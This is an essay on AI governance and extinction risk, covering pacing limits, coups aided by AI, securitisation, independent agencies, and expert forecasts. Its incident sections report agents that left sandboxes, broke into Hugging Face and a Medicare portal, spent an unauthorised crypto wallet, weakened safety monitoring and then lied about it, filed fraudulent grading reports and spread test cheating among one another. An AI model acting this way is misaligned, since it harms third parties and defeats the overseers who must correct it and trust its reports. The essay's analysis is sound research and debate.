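On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before passing a limit. Shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI said that its own pause in September, after an AI agent escaped a test environment, came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). That month its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough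 to keep scaling responsibly at top speed "for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

The proposal needs a way to measure ability, and OpenAI suggests perplexity. If a model gives probability *p* to each word that actually comes next in a text, its perplexity over *N* words is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but pointed out that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could respect the limit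 and put its effort into that stage instead.

Openly available models give a rough idea of the size of this gap. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models*, Ivanov found that at a fixed perplexity, their general abilities still rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, particularly once a cap gave companies a reason to concentrate on all the methods it didn't restrict.

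A better measure would still leave open who enforces the limits. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Governments normally set and enforce such limits, and the companies may need a government's permission even to agree on them, because competition law often forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. A company can also reorganise its own safeguards at any time. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban, cites an August report in the Financial Times that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models had crossed a danger threshold.

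Still, voluntary action can start before a law passes. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the signatories asked developers to agree immediately on a pacing framework that outsiders could verify, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They did not want the framework to replace government action.

### Appeals from inside and outside the industry

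Many people who build AI have asked for government help. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The number later reached roughly 1,300. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed, printed the text in *Import AI 467* and called the difficulty a giant collective action problem, meaning that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

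These signatories might lose money and status if AI slowed, which makes their worry more credible, but signing required little of them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause, so a company's chief scientist could sign it and continue at full speed. The statement also does not ask the president to take personal charge, though any international effort would need approval from whoever directs American foreign policy.

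In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who leads ControlAI, urges governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". ControlAI defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any nation. If it would be that powerful, his urgency makes sense, because no government could then punish the builders or undo the damage. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in the United States and Britain have introduced bills for a ban. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support one of them, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

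Amodei rejects even a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose great benefits. Lifland would pause AI research to negotiate with China, and would resume it only if China refused a deal, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. A permanent ban would also have to define superintelligence before anyone has built it, and the argument over perplexity suggests that experts do not yet know how to measure how close an AI system is to superintelligence.

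### What only a national leader has

Supporters of leader-led government can point to five assets that companies and regulators lack, at least in combination:

- **Authority across departments.** A defence ministry may want the most capable model quickly while a science ministry wants more testing. Only someone above both can settle the matter.
- **Secret intelligence.** A leader can learn about foreign AI projects or stolen model weights, while a regulator may know only what companies disclose.
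- **Emergency powers.** Many countries let the head of government act within hours when a new law would take months.
- **Access to foreign counterparts.** Leaders can commit their countries to agreements. Amodei credits the White House with steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
- **An electoral mandate.** How much risk of extinction to accept in exchange for cures and economic growth is partly a question of values, on which a computer scientist has no special authority.

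A leader can share some of these assets. Officials with security clearance can read the same intelligence, and a parliament can give an agency power to stop a model in an emergency. Overruling ministers and committing the country to a treaty are much harder to delegate. The leader's mandate may be weaker than it looks, since a leader who barely mentioned AI during the campaign can hardly claim that voters chose a policy on it. Voters also seldom reward politicians for preventing disasters.

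Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to a wise tree that takes a whole day to say hello. A determined president can speed up an administration, which is perhaps the best practical reason for involving one. But "taking charge" could mean setting goals, budgets and foreign policy, or personally deciding which models companies may train. The objections that follow apply much more strongly to personal control.

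### Concentration of power

A leader who controls the most capable AI might use it to stay in office. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar list heads of state among the people most likely to seize power with AI, alongside military officials and the heads of AI projects. They think such a seizure could happen even in established democracies.

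"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" describes three ways advanced AI would make a coup easier. Institutions could replace people with AI systems loyal only to the person at the top. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system during development, and the people who later relied on it might not find out. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems that surpass human experts at planning, cyberattacks or designing weapons. Any of these could reduce a plotter's need for human helpers.

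A leader could use AI to seize power without putting soldiers in the streets. The interview with Davidson described in Wiblin (2025), *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, covers elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks and balances. A president might replace civil servants with AI systems one office at a time, and defend each change as a way to save money. If the president later ignored a court ruling, few officials would be left to resign, leak documents or refuse to carry out the president's orders.

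Leaving AI to companies does not remove the danger. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how governments could come to depend on a company's systems for critical operations, giving the company political power that nobody planned. If the technology spread widely, more people could misuse it and governments would find it harder to monitor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrating the technology nor spreading it is automatically safe, and that much depends on accountability and on whether people can challenge decisions.

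A government that limits what companies may train gains much less power than one that owns the best model. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that commercial competition helps to prevent concentrated power. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that argument, but the argument is still a reason to prefer rules for several developers over one national project. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports that participants in a forecasting workshop considered what would happen if a US government project were the first to build a highly advanced system, and put the chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control it at 46 per cent.

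Legislators who want a leader to act on AI can lower the risk of a coup. They can require independent checks for hidden loyalties in AI systems, give courts and opposition parties access to the government's systems, and forbid deploying military AI that would follow illegal orders. These safeguards would have to be in place early, because a leader who already had the means to seize power would be unlikely to approve them.

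### Treating AI as a security emergency

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed a theory of how issues become matters of security. A speaker presents an issue as an existential threat to something people value and asks for emergency measures outside the normal rules. If the audience agrees, the speaker can act with more secrecy and less debate. They called this process securitisation and usually regarded it as a failure of normal politics. The claim that AI is an existential threat that national leaders should govern has almost exactly the form they described.

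Securitisation could damage AI safety in particular. Secrecy would keep outside researchers from studying failures, and officials might treat critics as security risks. A campaign to protect humanity may also become an effort to protect one nation from its rivals, and a nation that fears losing an AI race will usually want its own AI sooner. The two fears combine easily, as when Amodei calls for slower development and insists in the same essay that authoritarian states must not win the race.

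Securitisation theory explains how people come to accept emergency measures. It does not show that any particular threat is imaginary, and a government that kept to normal procedure during a real emergency could also do great harm. Rita Floyd, in *The Morality of Security* (2019), argues that securitisation can be justified if the threat is real, the response is proportionate and extraordinary measures are likely to work better than the alternatives. By that standard, governments should pass ordinary laws requiring tests, inspections and incident reports before turning to emergency powers, if there is time.

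### Who profits from alarm, and what it crowds out

Companies that warn about AI may benefit from the rules that follow. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described a similar pattern in American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because they removed legal competition. A large AI company could similarly welcome expensive licences that a new rival could not afford. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha acknowledges the familiar critique that Amodei stirs up fear to protect his market position, but rejects it and sees a sense of duty instead.

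Amodei's sincerity matters less than the content of the rules. A costly licence for every model would favour large companies, but a limit on only the most capable models would mainly affect the leading AI companies, including Anthropic. Many people who warn of extinction, such as academics, do not sell AI.

Companies can also profit from reassurance about AI's risks. A leader may be easier to win over than a bureaucracy because companies need to persuade only one person. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police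 yourselves".

Other critics worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is harming now, such as job applicants rejected by a biased program. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risk did not make participants less concerned about immediate harms. This only partly answers the objection, because a leader's time is more limited than a voter's capacity for concern. Some measures, such as independent testing and protection for whistleblowers, would help with both kinds of harm, but a ban on superintelligence would not help the rejected job applicants.

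### The case for independent agencies

Politicians sometimes benefit from a decision before its harms appear. A government that cuts interest rates ahead of an election may get a short boom before the vote and inflation after it, which is why many countries let independent central banks set rates. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed several central bank governors and pressed for low rates, and official inflation passed 80 per cent in 2022. Leaders face a similar temptation with AI, since fast development could raise growth before the next election and any disaster might come after it.

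Specialists can also resist pressure to approve a particular product. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide despite repeated requests from the company that wanted to sell it. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. A president would probably never have read the application. President Trump's remark that the only guardrail AI needs is a smart president suggests the opposite arrangement, in which safety depends entirely on one person's good judgement.

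The comparison with central banks has limits. Central banks have decades of experience and can measure inflation every month, whereas nobody can yet measure alignment reliably. Countries that dislike inflation may also be more likely to create independent central banks, so independence may explain only part of their low inflation. Agencies can also fail badly. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing do much of the safety certification of its 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. An AI regulator would also be tempted to rely on the companies' own experts, because few other people understand the most advanced models.

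An agency also has no right to decide by itself how much risk the public should bear. A legislature could set the acceptable level of risk in law and leave the agency to apply it to each model, much as a government may give its central bank an inflation target. Without such an instruction, officials would be making a major political decision and presenting it as technical advice.

### Leader-led, agency-led and international designs

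| Design | Who decides whether a dangerous model may go ahead | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader-led | The president or prime minister, with a small staff | Can act quickly, overrule departments and bargain abroad | Depends on one person's judgement and adds to that person's power |
| Agency-led | Specialists applying a law | Brings expertise, continuity and decisions that people can appeal | Needs political backing and cannot bind other countries |
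| International | A body that states create by treaty | Can represent nearly everyone who bears the risk | Takes time to create, and powerful states may refuse to join |

A leader-led design need not be strict, as Trump's voluntary accord shows. Amodei's proposals are closer to the agency-led design. He wants the government to be able to stop companies from releasing dangerous models, or from training or using them internally, under a defined administrative process that prevents arbitrary or secretive decisions. He would also make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and let a qualified agency extend the wait. Lifland supports the power to block models, but expects disputes over individual ones because the science of assessing their risks is so immature. He thinks even a flawed government decision is better than trusting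 companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

Support for an international approach is also growing. Leading scientists called in 2026 for a new international body to coordinate efforts to contain AI risks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. In September, world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but said the situation required practical solutions.

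These designs can work together, with leaders negotiating a treaty and agencies enforcing it at home. The need for each depends largely on how long it would take to make advanced AI safe. In the AI Futures Project's model, Amodei's waiting period delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, on generous assumptions. If a few months were enough, a national agency could enforce the wait without a treaty. Lifland thinks that bringing the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. A US regulator could not provide that much time alone, because the leaders of both countries would have to agree to wait.

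## Model tests and recorded incidents

How long it would take to make advanced AI safe depends partly on how present systems behave. Researchers learn about this from tests, in which they put a model in a designed situation, and from incidents, in which a model does something nobody planned. A test can show that a behaviour is possible. Apollo Research found that several models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, would try to disable oversight or deceive their developers when strongly instructed to pursue a goal (Fortune, 2026). Few users give such instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. Incidents show what models do without anyone arranging it, but the public hears only about those that somebody noticed and disclosed. Neither tests nor incidents measure the chance of extinction, because no system has yet been in a position to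 cause it.

The UK government reported in December 2025 that no model had behaved in a harmful or spontaneous way in tests by its AI Security Institute, which examines frontier models and advises ministers, but the record from 2026 is very different.

### The cases OpenAI published

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. The models were supposed to stay in isolated environments, but they reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this largely to agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) trying to cheat by finding the answers elsewhere.

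The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. Many agents already had the right answer. They kept working for days because they wrongly believed the grading program would also check how they had found it, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

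Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords, information and access that might help the group. This is close to what the argument from power-seeking predicts. It supports the claims that power is useful for many goals and that some capable agents will pursue it, but gives much less support to the claim Thorstad considers essential, that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. These agents were trying to pass a test, and were so disorganised that they got in one another's way.

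*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In one, a government website refused an agent's request, and the agent found a way in and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, although its reasoning had included questions, several times, about whether its actions were ethical. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it. Its written reasoning included a question about whether it had permission, then described the money as "effectively abandoned". Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o therefore proved little, because a model can raise the right moral question and still act badly.

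Training may have encouraged this behaviour. Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks automated graders rewarded cheating they failed to notice. OpenAI found that agents increasingly looked for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools during one training run, and that training then reinforced the habit. That run contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity. If Bengio is right, better grading would help. But AI models do much of the grading, and the most recent of the 19 cases involved a grader that tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

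Other companies' models have also crossed such limits. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a security challenge that the institute ran 122 times in July with several models. In 10 of those runs, or about 8 per cent, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute contained the problem about an hour after discovering it. OpenAI says its models caused only two of the 19 events the institute identified in its cyber testing, and another company's models caused the rest. The 8 per cent figure is a poor guide to ordinary use because the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters.

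### The Medicare breach

On 19 June an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Someone at OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another government body, then turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

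| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that takes security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Government staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the security flaw |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

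The Australian government therefore did not learn of the breach for 83 days, and it took another nine to tell the prime minister's office. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the government's own security agencies had not detected the breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that the company had taken "way too long", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He said the breach happened on 18 July, a month later than the date in the tabled documents. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the breach might have affected three other government systems.

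The damage was small. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive". He was worried because nobody had asked the agent to break in. The delay matters more for the existential argument than the data does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to notice dangerous systems early, and here the developer may have needed almost eight weeks to notice what its own agent had done. Rules that require companies to report incidents could shorten the time between discovery and disclosure, but not the time before discovery.

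### Caught, minor and over-persistent

Sceptics can accept these facts and still doubt that they point towards catastrophe. People found and fixed the problems, the harm was minor, and the agents seem to have been too persistent rather than hostile. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune that the Hugging Face incident showed no sign of scheming or of an attempt to mislead users. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, worries about models that go beyond their instructions, but said that the "logical loops" needed to turn this into an existential question were "quite significant and severe" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*).

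Over-persistence is a less reassuring explanation than it sounds, because the argument from power-seeking does not require malice. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* points out that misalignment was always going to look like a system doing what it was told in a way nobody wanted. The instruction was not especially ambiguous either. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Scientific American that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods.

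Some later cases fit the innocent explanation less well. TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* describes agents that weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring, including one that then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI thought the behavior might be "benign" excessive persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

People caught the agents in every incident the public knows about, but this is true by definition, and they were sometimes slow. An OpenAI team saw signs of the message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how much it mattered. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off. Outside researchers revealed about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a dormant German wiki, which the company had not disclosed, according to SiliconANGLE's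 *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

The sceptics' strongest argument is that the harm was minor. The newsletter Transformer describes the Hugging Face incident as a textbook case of "misalignment and loss of control", but it was probably only a deviation, the mildest degree on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose. None of the published cases came close to the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. The cases are better evidence for his third premise, that developers find it hard to build capable systems that do not seek power in unintended ways. They cannot show whether the problem is getting worse, because OpenAI began publishing cases systematically only in September.

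### A model that failed its tests

In August Sam Altman said in an interview, quoted by the newsletter thezvi, that OpenAI was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". In September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported more deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

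This episode supports both sides. The tests found a problem before the model reached the public, and the company gave up a launch because of it, as people who trust developers would hope. But one of the best-funded developers in the world had trained a flagship model that it could not align to its own satisfaction. A shelved model can also still do harm. The agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents were running inside OpenAI, and the company never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity.

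### How cheating spreads among agents

The agents in the Hugging Face incident influenced one another. One paused because it recognised that its next step was unauthorised, and another then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. Nobody can tell from an incident how much such influence matters, because it can't be rerun without the other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that made the equivalent comparison. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, fixed the design, sample size and predictions before each experiment, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards.

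Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, one of which was wrong, much as a calculator test might wrongly require 2 + 2 to equal 5. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by making the calculator return 5 for that one sum.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
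|---|---|
| No other agents' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

In networks of 256 agents with unlabelled work, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Early warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment with unlabelled work, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the warning came after the system had accepted a cheat, 82 per cent of agents still cheated.

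Agents may have treated acceptance as permission. Simply telling agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat. Agents may also have copied a method that worked, which would explain why many imitated even cheats that had been rejected. Neither explanation involves agents conspiring. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again later in the same conversation, but the effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

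A model that passes its tests alone can behave quite differently in a group, and companies increasingly use agents in groups. It is uncertain how far this finding generalises. The study covered 20,111 agents, but about 80 per cent of them ran on one OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so copying is not inevitable. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than its OpenAI rival, which is a reason not to rank the companies on this result.

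### AI that does AI research

The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on AI systems becoming good at AI research. They already do some of the work of building other models. For example, OpenAI's automated graders score what other models do, and those scores can affect how the models behave later. The graders make mistakes. Forlini reports that in the hospital data case, the grader did not consistently flag the agent's misconduct and marked some of the agent's responses correct.

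Grading requires much less than running a research programme. As long as people have to choose the projects and interpret the results, they will be the kind of slow component that Thorstad thinks can delay a whole process. Automation might also speed up capability work more than alignment work, because developers find capability easier to measure.

Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement. An engineer who has a model write code for its successor is clearly doing routine development. Perrigo (2026) reports in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* that companies are aiming for true recursive self-improvement even as they warn about it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive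 self-improvement* that in June Anthropic asked developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors.

The AI Security Institute has also become more worried. On 30 November the British government published a letter from the institute's directors to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes its main points. The directors wrote that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much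 more capable systems. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham responded by calling for international action.

The letter is worth taking seriously because the institute tests the leading models and does not sell any. But the letter's central judgement is an openly uncertain forecast. A lack of evidence that safety methods will work is also different from evidence that they will fail. In December the institute added that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

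### Cyberattacks

Burnham also told a parliamentary committee that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. One attack had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), investigators had not finished, but the speed and nature of the attack suggested the attackers had used AI tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years.

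These attacks are evidence of catastrophic risk rather than existential risk. A long failure of the power grid could kill many people, but the survivors could repair it. The attackers are also people using AI as a tool, so their success is little evidence about whether AI systems would act against their users. Tests of attacking ability have the same limit. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the AI Security Institute stressed it had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview explicit instructions and access.

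## Expert surveys and forecasts of catastrophe

Researchers have asked people with relevant knowledge to estimate the probability of extinction, because tests and incidents do not provide one. The estimates range from almost 0% to almost 100%.

### What AI researchers said

The largest survey is by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Those who answered about extinction each saw one of three questions:

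| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| The first question, limited to the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The outcome in the second question is only one way the outcome in the first could happen, so it cannot be more probable. Yet its median estimate was twice as high, perhaps because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures, so a campaigner can cite the mean of 16 per cent while a sceptic cites the median of 5 per cent from the same answers.

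Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey, but he declined. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions assumed the point of view of people who already feared existential risk. Only about one in seven of those invited took part. Grace and colleagues checked for bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but this check cannot rule out that worried people within each group were more likely to answer.

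Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. When Kestin and Soares put a similar question to people attending a Harvard event on AI risk, the median answer before the event was around 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure. They worded the question slightly differently and asked it more than two years later, but people who chose to attend such an event are not a representative sample.

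### Experts, superforecasters and their disagreement

Experts on a danger may overrate it because they chose to study it. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, tried to test their judgement against that of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months of 2022 making forecasts. They worked alone at first, then with others from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

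The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Months of argument did little to close the gap. Users of the prediction website Metaculus are closer to the experts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 they gave human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 a 5 per cent chance on average, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points of that.

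The institute then looked for the source of the disagreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it brought together 22 people, some very concerned about AI and others sceptical, and asked them to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

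The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of AI severely harming humanity over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. Severe harm meant outcomes such as a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics expected large changes to take longer and people to adapt along the way. No single test result by 2030 is likely to overturn that view, because it is a general one about how the world works.

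Some AI researchers may be sceptical of catastrophic risk because they don't know the arguments for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, and that the least concerned tended to know least about AI safety concepts. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry may have come first. The superforecasters in the paired study also remained unconvinced after hearing the arguments at length.

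The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks its current panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts. In the May and June 2026 round, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. One airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, so these figures don't directly measure the risk of extinction. Expecting such an event is also compatible with optimism about AI. In the previous round, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), about 70 per cent of superforecasters and 58 per cent of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

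### The numbers of September 2026

People in the industry often state a "p(doom)", their probability that AI causes an existential disaster. Such figures made headlines in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, as writing that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He considered the current risk low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance within a decade was "not unreasonable", according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026).

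Other figures come from Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) and the notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Neel Nanda's figure comes from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Some of these people gave their estimates before September.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome and date |
|---|---|---|
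| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", no date |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, no date |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome, no date |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom", no date |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | "Doom", no date |
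| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction, no date |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | No figure | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |

The people in the table were answering different questions, so their figures are not directly comparable. Williams's figure applies only if nobody intervenes. If he thought there was a 90 per cent chance of effective intervention, his overall estimate could be as low as 7 per cent, below Hubinger's. Amodei's "catastrophic outcome" may include disasters that humanity would survive. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, avoided numbers and spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

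Shendruk objects that a figure such as 10 per cent sounds scientific although no data support it. Hinton largely agrees, and told CNN in August that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". A guess can still be sincere and informed, so Hubinger's statement is good evidence that someone who studies these systems every day is very worried, but it does little to show that the true risk is 10 per cent rather than 2 or 30.

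### Why more respondents do not settle the matter

Narayanan and Kapoor went further in a 2024 essay, arguing that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of past fires, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count, and no agreed theory for calculating the chance of one.

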